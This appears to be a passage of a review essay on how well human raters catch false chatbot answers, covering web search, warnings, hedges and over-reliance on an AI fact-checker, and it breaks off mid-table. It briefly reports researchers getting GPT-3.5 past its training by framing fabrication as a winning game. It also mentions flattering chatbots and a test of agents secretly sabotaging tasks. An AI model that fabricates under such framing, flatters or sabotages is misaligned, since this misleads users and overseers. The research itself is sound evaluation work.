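One independent experiment suggests that people don't have to run the search themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared its responses in advance and varied whether each answer was right, had an explanation, and had clickable sources. Sources led participants to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, while explanations increased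 reliance on both.

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were fixed, like Nahar and colleagues' three Google results, yet they helped true answers as well. However, they were part of Theta's response and so appeared to support its answer, whereas Google results are separate from the chatbot. Kim and colleagues also measured whether people followed the chatbot when answering a question, rather than how accurate they rated its answer. Their result makes it harder to argue that only self-directed search can raise belief in true answers, but it doesn't identify what the fixed Google results lacked.

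A cleaner test would show each participant in one group the results page that someone in another group had found. Both groups would then see the same evidence, so any remaining difference would have to come from doing the search.

Showing people that sources exist seems to do little. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons below the answer that people couldn't open. The icons did not significantly change how accurate people thought the answer was. Across all versions, people rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy on average and incorrect ones 3.63. The incorrect answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times the correct one.

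### Confidence, need for cognition and opinions of the chatbot

Participants who did their own searching reported more confidence in their judgements overall than those in the other two groups. Their confidence was partly justified, since their ratings separated true from false answers best. But they still rated slightly false answers above 3 points on average, so some of them had probably accepted an error and become surer of it. Kim and colleagues likewise found that people were more confident in their final answers when the chatbot supplied sources. Developers who give more weight to ratings from confident raters should therefore be careful, because searching may raise raters' confidence more than their accuracy.

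Nahar and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. People with a high need for cognition rated grossly false answers lower than other participants did, but the two groups' ratings of true and slightly false answers did not differ.

This pattern makes sense because someone who stops to think can reject a claim about a secret neon green sun without any evidence, but can't work out Napoleon's height that way. The result implies that hiring thoughtful raters may help developers catch absurd errors but do little to catch plausible ones.

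*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the group's latest experiment, measured a related trait, the need for cognitive closure, which is a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People high in this trait were somewhat worse at spotting false answers. The gap between true and false answers was 0.72 points among them and 0.93 among people low in the trait (one standard deviation above and below the average).

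Participants in both search conditions had a lower opinion of the chatbot overall than those without search. This is reasonable if they caught it in errors, especially since two of the three grades of answer were false. But search can then affect more than the rating of a single claim. A rater who has just caught a chatbot inventing something may mark down its next answer before checking it, much as raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment marked irrelevant answers as factually wrong.

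### What a warning does without any evidence

A warning takes far less time and effort than a web search. In the 2024 experiment, Nahar and colleagues had 419 people rate 18 GPT-3.5 answers each, six of each grade, without giving them search results. For about half of the participants, every answer carried a warning modelled on one ChatGPT displayed at the time: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

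This study reports detection rates as well as average ratings. It counts some responses as unsure, apparently those at the midpoint of the scale. The share of answers that participants misjudged is 100% minus the correct and unsure shares.

| Answer | Warning | Average rating | Judged accurate | Unsure | Judged inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 3.97 | 72.5% | 18.9% | 8.6% |
| True | Yes | 4.00 | 72.1% | 19.9% | 8.0% |
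| Slightly false | No | 3.27 | 50.1% | 24.6% | 25.3% |
| Slightly false | Yes | 3.13 | 45.8% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Grossly false | No | 2.56 | 27.3% | 24.3% | 48.4% |
| Grossly false | Yes | 2.30 | 22.7% | 19.9% | 57.4% |

With the warning, participants caught about 6 more slightly false answers in every hundred and 9 more grossly false ones, and false alarms did not rise. The warning widened the gap between true and slightly false answers by 0.17 points, from 0.70 to 0.87. In the later experiment, the gap widened by 0.30 points with fixed search results and by 0.42 with participants' own searches. These increases are only loosely comparable because the two experiments used different models and answers.

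A general warning does not identify which answers are false. Its effect on ratings may have differed between true and false answers because some participants already doubted the false ones, and the warning led them to act on those doubts. It could not help participants who had no doubts. Even with the warning, participants judged 46% of slightly false answers accurate.

The researchers describe detection without the warning as "at or below chance levels", which is too harsh for the grossly false answers. Someone choosing at random among five ratings would pick one of the two lowest 40% of the time, and participants judged 48% of these answers inaccurate. They judged only 25% of the slightly false answers inaccurate, well below chance, as one would expect from people who mostly trust what they read.

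The warning had less effect on whether participants pressed the like, dislike and share buttons under each answer. Those who saw it disliked false answers more often, but their likes and shares did not change significantly. They liked 49% of the slightly false answers, compared with 55% among participants who saw no warning. A developer who trained a model on those likes would be rewarding about half of the slightly false answers.

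Later studies give less reason to rely on warnings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma in their lives with a flattering chatbot. A banner explaining that the AI was sycophantic slightly reduced their trust in it, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, and had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a much smaller study with 378 responses, participants generally found advice credible whatever disclaimer came with it, rating its likelihood of being correct at 4.04 out of 5 on average. Neither study tested whether people could pick out false facts, so they don't contradict the 2024 result. They suggest that people can notice a warning, change their opinion of the chatbot and still follow its advice.

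### From ratings to detection rates

*Catch Me if You Search* measures average ratings, and very different behaviour can produce the same average. If ten people all rate a false answer 3, none has accepted or caught it. The average is also 3 if five people catch it and rate it 1 while the other five accept it completely and rate it 5.

The 2024 figures allow a rough conversion from rating points to detection rates. When the warning lowered the average rating of slightly false answers by 0.14 points, detection rose by 6.5 percentage points. For grossly false answers, the rating fell by 0.26 points and detection rose by 9 percentage points. One rating point therefore corresponded to between 35 and 46 percentage points of detection. If ratings of true answers stayed the same with fixed search results, ratings of slightly false ones must have fallen by 0.30 points, which would mean that participants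 caught about 10 to 14 more of these errors in every hundred. This is only a guess at the scale of the effect, since search may change ratings differently from a warning. A participant who finds proof of an error might lower a rating from 5 to 1, whereas one who sees a warning might lower it from 4 to 3.

Preference ratings are a less direct measure of detection, because a rater may recognise an error and still prefer the answer that contains it. In the 2026 experiment, with 599 participants, Nahar and colleagues had some versions of a chatbot decline to answer certain questions. Participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, by 0.82 points on average, but were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. When refusals were rare, a short explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5, but it did not help significantly when they were frequent.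 Search would improve the accuracy of such ratings but might not change this preference, so raters would also need instructions to reward an honest "I don't know".

### Errors made to order

Nahar and colleagues told the models which kind of error to write, and they acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the results may not resemble the errors chatbots make by themselves. In 2024 they had to get round GPT-3.5's training by presenting the task as a game that the model would win by producing convincing fabrications. Some of its errors sound theatrical, such as the sun's "surprisingly" violet hue, and a reader might notice the style before checking the fact.

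How the errors are made seems to matter as much as search does. Without search or a warning, the gap between true and slightly false answers was 0.70 points in 2024 but only 0.32 in 2025. That 0.38-point drop is about as large as the improvement from search. The 2026 gap of 0.82 is not directly comparable, because that experiment had only one grade of false answer, written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer therefore can't take 0.62 or 0.74 as the result to expect from raters who search. The improvement over no search is a better guide, though it might also change with other errors.

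Current chatbots make some errors that are harder to check than any in these experiments. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test called HalluHard, in which models sometimes cited a real source but attributed invented details to it. A quick search would confirm that the source exists, but to catch the error, a rater has to open the source and look for the details.

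### Questions the web answers well

TruthfulQA's questions cover misconceptions that many websites explain and correct, and in 2024 the researchers also skipped questions on obscure subjects. This probably explains why 91% of the result sets contained a correct answer. Raters of real conversations will see questions about local history, recent events and little-known people, for which a search may return nothing useful.

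This weakness is serious because models are most likely to invent facts that are rare in their training text, and those facts are often rare on the web too. Search may therefore help raters least with the claims that chatbots most often get wrong. If the benefit of fixed results depended entirely on finding a correct answer, and only 45% of result sets contained one, the increase in the gap would shrink from 0.30 points to about 0.15.

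The models in the experiment also date from 2024. Chatbots that search the web now make fewer of the errors that a rater could correct with one query. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 Thinking with web search answered 95.1% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, close to the maximum possible given errors in the test. When such a model gets a fact wrong, it may already have retrieved the page that a rater would find first. The rater then has to do better than the model's own search, which Nahar and colleagues' participants did not have to do.

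The findings about human raters should stay relevant longer than those about the chatbots, because people still read search results much as they did in 2025. However, the growing number of AI-written answers on those pages may make checking faster and less independent. No one appears to have directly replicated the three-way comparison, with either the original models or newer ones.

### Search as a requirement

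Participants in the own-search condition had to search for every answer and supply screenshots. The results therefore apply most directly to annotation projects that require raters to search and record it, as LaMDA's did by requiring them to verify every factual claim. They provide little evidence about projects where searching is optional, because a hurried rater can skip it. Participants also rated only nine answers each. A paid rater who judges dozens a day may search carefully at first but later only glance at the first result, and the experiment was too short to detect such a change.

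## When people can search but still accept false answers

Nahar and colleagues gave participants search results or required them to search, but in ordinary use, people decide for themselves whether to check an answer. Many never check, and those who do may find pages that repeat the error.

### Who checks when checking is optional

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each question appeared together with the chatbot's answer and links to its sources. The answer was right for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search for the question, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the address of each page they opened.

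The questions were hard because websites give conflicting answers to them. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but many websites give Asian elephants, the subject of a more famous 2006 study. For each question, the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer.

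Participants did far worse when the chatbot was wrong. For a question of average difficulty, the researchers' regression implies that a typical participant was correct about 70% of the time when the chatbot was right and 23% when it was wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. In the same regression, a right answer from the chatbot multiplied a participant's odds of being correct (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by e^2.06, or nearly eight.

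Most people either checked every answer on the web or checked none. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 54 for some, and 63 for none. About 28% opened no outside page of any kind, including other AI tools, and 13% did not even send the chatbot a message. When asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. That is about twice the 54 whose use of web pages varied between questions.

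Selective checking is useful only if people check wrong answers more often than right ones, and these participants did not. Whether the chatbot was right had almost no effect on whether they opened a web page (*p* = 0.92). Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor, and an increase of one standard deviation cut the odds of opening an ordinary web page by about 93%. People with more trust were more likely to question the chatbot itself, even though it might have made the error. People were somewhat more likely to open a web page if they thought the question was difficult for a chatbot.

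Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, though they treat it as an attitude that participants brought with them. Someone who had just found two errors in the chatbot's answers would probably report less trust, so part of the relationship may exist because checking lowered trust.

Half of the participants used a warm chatbot, whose answers began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Warmth did not change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (coefficient 0.72, *p* = 0.03). The researchers conclude that warmth increases over-reliance, or following an AI's output when it is wrong. However, the coefficient for right answers was almost as large, at 0.66, and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), so warmth may make people agree more with right and wrong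 answers alike. Warmth did not significantly reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong.

### Why checking with another AI predicted accuracy

Participants who consulted other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summaries, gave more correct answers, while those who opened more ordinary web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with other AI tools as an alternative to web search. But participants chose their own sources, so those who consulted other AI sources may have differed from the rest in effort or skill.

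A further analysis supports this doubt. People who opened more AI pages across the whole task were more accurate than other people (*p* < 0.001), but a given person was no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual (coefficient 0.00). If a second AI had improved individual answers, people should have been more accurate on those questions, unless they consulted one mainly on questions they found hard.

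AI sources also predicted accuracy only when the experiment's chatbot was right (*p* = 0.02), with no significant relationship when it was wrong (*p* = 0.33). The study therefore provides little evidence that a second AI helps people catch errors. Raters can also over-rely on an AI fact-checker.

Web search did poorly partly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results, so participants who searched were likely to find the same answers. Search may work better for questions with a clear answer online. For a fairer comparison, researchers could randomly assign people to check answers with a second AI, with web pages, or not at all.

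### An answer on the screen discourages searching

Everyone in that experiment saw a chatbot's answer, so it can't show how the answer affected their willingness to search. An earlier experiment by some of the researchers behind the Theta study allows that comparison because some participants saw no chatbot answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. A randomly chosen 114 saw only the questions. The others also saw answers, with links, that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had written in July 2023. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that".

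| | Question only | AI answers, no hedges | AI answers, half hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based the answer on their own web search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% |
| Correct overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 |

The second and third rows of the first column cover the same questions, but those participants never saw the AI's answers. Seeing a wrong answer from the AI roughly halved accuracy, from 64.7% to 33.0%, and didn't save time.

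The comparison of search rates exaggerates people's reluctance to check. People without an AI answer had to search for an answer, whereas those who had one would have been searching to verify it. Raters are like the second group, because they always have an answer in front of them.

Relying on the AI may be sensible for an ordinary user. If the error rates in the table stayed the same, seeing unhedged AI answers would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right on more than about 75% of such questions, and current chatbots probably exceed that on many subjects. But finding errors is a large part of a rater's job, and a rater who followed the chatbot in the same way would miss two-thirds of its errors.

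Hedges prompted some people to check the AI's answers. In the group that saw hedges, participants based 34% of their answers on their own search when the AI hedged and 23% when it did not. Errors may therefore be harder to catch when the wording is confident, partly because people are less likely to look anything up.

People also overstated how much they had checked. Participants who saw AI answers said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant said they assumed the answer was right if a link's title matched the AI's answer. A developer who asks raters to tick a box after checking the sources may therefore record far more checking than took place.

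### When searching makes a falsehood more believable

People who search can also end up believing a falsehood more firmly. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this with popular news articles in five experiments between 2019 and 2021. Participants in the United States read an article and judged whether its central claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. In the first and fifth experiments, one group searched the web before judging and another judged without searching. In the other three, participants judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. The study used professional fact-checkers' ratings as the correct answers.

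The table shows how searching changed the share of articles that participants rated true, in percentage points. The last column is the increase for true articles minus the increase for false ones, so a positive figure means searching helped people tell the two apart.

| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
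| 2. New articles, same people twice | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. The same articles, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Covid-19 articles, same people twice | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. New articles, separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

In the first experiment, the share of false articles that participants accepted rose from about 30% to 36%. The second experiment shows how this can happen. After searching, 17.6% of the people who had correctly judged an article false or misleading changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly judged one true changed it to false or misleading.

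Searching also raised belief in true articles, though not significantly in the second and fourth experiments. The differences in the last column have no consistent direction, so searching mainly made people believe more of what they read. Nahar and colleagues' participants did get better at telling true from false, perhaps because correct answers were easy to find online, whereas few reliable sites may have covered the stories in the false articles.

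### Low-quality results and copied queries

In Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment, a browser extension saved participants' Google results. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. The reliability scores came from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news websites. People whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article than people who had not searched. Those who saw only very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe it than people who had not searched.

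Participants' queries affected what they saw, so this comparison doesn't prove that unreliable sites caused the increase. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address. For false articles, 77% of these copied queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Excluding the original article from the results narrowed the gap to 57% versus 18%.

One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the queries that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the queries that contained "famine" without "engineered" in front of it. Reliable news sites were unlikely to use the phrase, so including it led people to pages that shared the article's view. At the rates above, however, queries that copied a headline or address made up only about a quarter of those that returned an unreliable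 site.

### How strong the evidence is

The effect was in the same direction in all five experiments, but the gold labels are uncertain. Agreement among the fact-checkers had a kappa of only 0.42, and the search effect was weaker for articles that more of them called false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only articles whose label would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their verdict, the effect was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments for which they report this test. Some participants who changed their verdict to true may have found a reasonable case for a disputed claim.

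In the fifth experiment, which found the largest effect, 62% of the search group dropped out, compared with 20% of the other group. The extension was awkward to use, which probably explains the difference. The remaining participants in the two groups had similar demographics but may have differed in patience or technical skill.

No one appears to have published a formal reply to the paper. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite result from a smaller sample of 104 people, who watched misleading videos and then searched the web. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, apparently on a five-point scale. They already doubted the videos, which may have led them to search for pages that debunked the claims.

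### Two errors about Alzheimer's disease

Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, found a pattern with ChatGPT's answers similar to the one with news articles. They recruited 15 people aged 22 to 27, from fields such as computer science, and showed them ChatGPT's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about Alzheimer's disease. Two answers were wrong. One said that people have recovered from the disease in rare cases, and the other said that tremor is common in people who have it. Participants judged the answers first from what they knew, then again beside ten Google results that they could open.

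With the search results, participants accepted an average of 21.7 of the 28 right answers, up from 19.6. But they also accepted an average of 1.47 of the 2 false answers, up from 1.00 (*p* = 0.052).

The researchers counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, so their rejections combine people who were unsure with people who thought the answer was wrong. Fifteen people each judged two wrong answers, giving 30 verdicts. Before seeing the search results, they accepted a wrong answer 15 times and called one incorrect only three times, so the other 12 verdicts were apparently "not sure". Afterwards, they accepted a wrong answer 22 times, so several people seem to have gone from being unsure to believing a wrong answer.

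For the tremor question, the search results mentioned the symptoms of Parkinson's disease but did not explain how they differ from those of Alzheimer's. Three people rejected the answer after seeing the results, compared with none before. For the claim about recovery, acceptance increased. According to Huang and Hong's abstract, the page also displayed a score for the overlap in wording. This score may have encouraged participants to mistake similar words for support.

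Participants opened an average of 20 links over the whole task, fewer than one per question. Those who opened more links accepted fewer wrong answers (correlation −0.63), but this is weak evidence because it comes from only 15 people and two errors. Everyone first judged the answers without search, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the search results from the effect of a second look.

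### Which chatbot errors a search should expose

How much a search helps probably depends on what the web contains about the error. Popular misconceptions should be the easiest errors to catch when many pages correct them, as with most of the questions in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. Search helps less when the misconception is still more common online than the correction. For example, a rater who looks up the mirror test may find several pages that credit elephants before one that mentions the earlier dolphin study.

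If a chatbot has just invented a claim, no page will repeat it, but a search may return something similar. Yazan and colleagues asked which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. None had, but the chatbot answered BlackRock. Several companies had made similar investments in other years or for other amounts, and a hurried rater could mistake one of these for confirmation. Participants were less confident in their answers to this question than to any other. A rater who searches for a newly invented claim is therefore likely to either doubt it or accept a false match, unless an AI summary on the results page repeats the claim.

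The pattern that Aslett and colleagues found should be strongest for falsehoods that have already spread online. The chatbot may have learned such a claim from the same pages that a search engine returns. If so, the rater reads the source of the error and mistakes it for independent confirmation.

The calculation for a search that finds nothing also works when a search finds a page that supports the claim. Suppose a rater thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, and 90% of true claims of this kind have a supporting page (these figures are all invented). If only 10% of false claims have one, finding such a page raises the probability to 97%. But if many sites repeat claims of this kind even when they are false, 80% of the false claims might have a supporting page, and finding one should raise the probability only to 82%. A rater who doesn't know that the claim has spread may feel 97% sure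 in both cases.

Raters can reduce this risk by searching for the underlying question in neutral words. To check whether a government has "engineered" a famine, for example, they should search for the state of the food supply. They should also check whether pages that agree have separate evidence or copied one another.

### How paid raters differ from these participants

Paid raters who are instructed to check answers are less likely to skip checking. Participants in the two chatbot experiments by Kim and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues had to answer a question and were free to accept the chatbot's answer. A rater has to judge the answer itself, and a developer can require a search for every claim, record the pages opened and reject work without evidence. The low rates of optional checking are therefore a poor guide to how often well-supervised raters check. They are more relevant to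 projects that allow raters to search but do not pay for the time it takes.

Requiring people to search does not solve the problem of misleading results. The participants in the fifth news experiment were the most like paid raters. They were crowdworkers who had to search on Google to receive full payment, and they were told to use the best evidence available and paste a link to it. Yet that experiment had the largest increase in belief in false articles. A developer who checks only that a rater has supplied a link would accept a link to an unreliable site that repeats the error.

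The instructions may have contributed, because they told participants who found no source they trusted to look for the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". Aslett and colleagues found similar effects with different wording in an additional experiment, so this instruction was probably not the main cause. It is still poor advice for raters, because answering "no evidence found" is safer than relying on a source they don't trust.

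Raters may gain skill from training and feedback, which these participants did not have. But far fewer of the answers raters judge are wrong than in the two chatbot experiments, where half were. A rater whose last 50 searches all confirmed the chatbot's answer has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

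## Raters and an AI assistant checking Gemini's answers

In most experiments on search, people judged quiz answers or news stories. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025, revised 2026) studied a task closer to ordinary annotation. They asked paid raters to check sentences that Google's own chatbot had written for its users, and built an AI program to check the same sentences. They then tested whether the raters and the program did better together than either did alone, which is what "complementarity" means here.

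All the raters, including those without AI help, could research the sentences online. Because no group worked without web search, the study can show what AI help adds for raters who can already search, but not how much searching itself improves their work. Nahar and colleagues measured the effect of searching.

### The sentences and their gold labels

The test set has 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged one sentence at a time. In an example that the researchers wrote to represent the set, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the chatbot explains that phosphorus and nitrogen cause algae to multiply. The sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." It is accurate, but a rater has to read the previous sentence to know what "these elements" refers to.

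Raters could call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, or say that it needed no checking. The researchers counted every verdict except "accurate" as inaccurate. They scored "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. This makes accuracy easy to calculate, but a rater who answered "unsupported" after finding no source for a true but poorly documented statement was marked wrong.

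Three raters from a separate group trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers dropped any sentence that one of the three thought needed no checking. They reviewed some of the labels and found them "very accurate", but they don't report how often the three raters agreed.

The paper also doesn't report how many of the 1,918 sentences were inaccurate, and it gives overall accuracy instead of separate rates for accepting inaccurate sentences and flagging accurate ones. The results therefore show which methods produced more correct verdicts, but not whether they did so by catching more errors or raising fewer false alarms.

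### How the AI rater reaches a verdict

The AI rater is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim. Each query returns about five results with short extracts, and it keeps searching until it has enough to judge.
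3. It selects the most useful quotations, which must match the extracts word for word.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim and gives the claim a verdict.
5. It judges the sentence accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

In one sample output, the program checks a sentence about strawberries by splitting it into two claims: that strawberries contain vitamin C, and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs. For the second claim, it quotes one page that gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another that lists 58.8 mg in 100 grams of strawberries. It rates both claims accurate.

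The program repeats the whole procedure 50 times for each sentence. A format check removes faulty runs, leaving about 33, and the most common verdict among those becomes the final verdict. The program's confidence is the share of valid runs that agree with that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate and 13 called it inaccurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with 61% confidence. Since only two verdicts were possible in practice, confidence ran from 50% to 100%.

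Confidence predicted accuracy fairly well on this test set. But it measures only consistency, and a program can be consistently wrong. If the top search result repeats a popular error, most of the 50 runs may find that page and give the same wrong answer.

### Sending doubtful sentences to people

In the first round, 475 people rated the sentences without AI help. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Individual raters matched the gold label 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater.

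A majority vote improved the human ratings. Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, and the most common verdict was right for 80.6% of sentences. An appendix gives 84.7% for the same round without explaining the difference. If five raters each had an independent 75% chance of being right about every sentence, their majority would be right 90% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that raters often made the same mistakes, which voting can't correct when most raters make them. They may have shared mistakes because some sentences were hard for everyone or because they read the same misleading pages.

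The gain from voting varies with the task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), a follow-up that Jain also led, compared individual and majority accuracy on nine sets of questions. On FACTS Search, a set of factual questions meant to be answered with web search, voting raised accuracy from 58.5% to 69.4%. On SHADE-Arena, where raters decide whether an AI agent is secretly sabotaging its task, voting lowered accuracy slightly, from 43.8% to 42.2%.

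Although the AI rater was more accurate overall, Jain and colleagues found that human raters did better on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. They therefore accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human raters' majority verdict otherwise. The percentages in the first row of the table follow from those in the other two rows.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI rater right | Human majority right |
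|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The improvement from routing is the share of sentences that go to people, multiplied by the difference in accuracy on those sentences:

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points.

This raises the total from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts, and people had to rate only 15% of the sentences.

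Routing doesn't correct the mistakes the AI makes confidently. The AI rater was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and the table implies that no person checked about 125 of them. Even if raters had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. A developer could reduce the number of unchecked errors by sending more sentences to people, but the raters were wrong more than twice as often as the AI on the sentences where it was confident.

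The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among those that gave the best result on this test set, and they acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing it. The gain is therefore probably somewhat larger than it would be on new sentences. The exact cut-off was not critical, since every cut-off in a range below 74% beat the AI alone. Trained fact-checkers may also disagree on the sentences where the AI's runs disagree. If so, the gold labels are least reliable for the 280 sentences that account for the whole gain.

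### Evidence with and without a verdict

The AI rater produces searches, quotations, reasoning and verdicts. To find out which of these help human raters, Jain and colleagues divided a pool of raters into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without AI help. Another saw only the AI's search queries and results, and a third also saw the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", with an AI argument that the sentence was accurate beside one that it was inaccurate.

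All nine assisted groups read a warning that the AI's information could mislead them. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups on the 280 doubtful sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and does not appear in the paper.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
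| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 71.3% in this table is only by coincidence the same as the figure in the routing calculation, which is a majority vote on all 280 sentences.)

Raters who saw the quotations without a verdict did better than unaided raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they led raters to reject many correct conclusions they would have reached by themselves. The warnings did not prevent this over-reliance. Raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. With a verdict alone, this effect came close to statistical significance but did not reach it.

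When the AI's verdict is wrong, showing raters only its evidence probably does less harm than also showing its explanation, because the AI may have found a good source and misread it. A rater who sees only the quotation may read it correctly, while one who also sees the explanation starts from the AI's misreading.

The harm from verdicts and reasoning is better established than the benefit of evidence. The reported *p*-value for the harm is below 0.001 in both groups that saw the quotations, reasoning and verdicts, with or without a confidence score. Overall accuracy was 73.3% with evidence and 67.3% without help (*p* = 0.023), but this was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If no form of help had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would be roughly 19%. Overall accuracy with evidence also did not differ significantly from accuracy with most of the other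 kinds of help, including the full output.

Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference to raters' accuracy, which was 68.7%. Raters could already search for themselves, so a list of results gave them little new. The AI's selection of a few relevant sentences from those results seems to have been the useful part. Debate produced the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, but this was not significantly different from the accuracy of unaided raters. Raters in the debate group had twice as much text to read as those in any other group, and the researchers suggest that some of them ignored it. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

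Raters in every assisted group spent longer on each sentence than unaided raters did, and those who saw only search results took the longest. A developer deciding whether to give raters evidence therefore has to weigh the gain in accuracy against the extra time.

A bonus for accuracy did not stop raters from over-relying on the AI either. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unaided raters then scored 67.1% on sentences that the AI got wrong, up from 61.4%, which suggests that they made more effort on hard cases. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. With the bonus, the benefit of seeing only the evidence shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

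Over-reliance can also bias an evaluation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but they did not work faster. When the researchers used those labels to grade the model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who lets raters see an AI's verdicts and then measures the AI against their ratings will likewise overlook some of its errors.

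### Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanations

An earlier experiment found the same pattern and, unlike the DeepMind study, included people who had no evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Half the claims were true, and all came from a game in which players try to fool one another with statements based on Wikipedia. Sixteen people saw only the claims. Others also saw either the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs or an explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which had read the same paragraphs and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

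People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Wikipedia passages raised this to 73% and ChatGPT's explanations to 74%. Reading an explanation took about 1 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for the passages. Explanations looked like the better choice overall, but not once the researchers separated the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly from the rest.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
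|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
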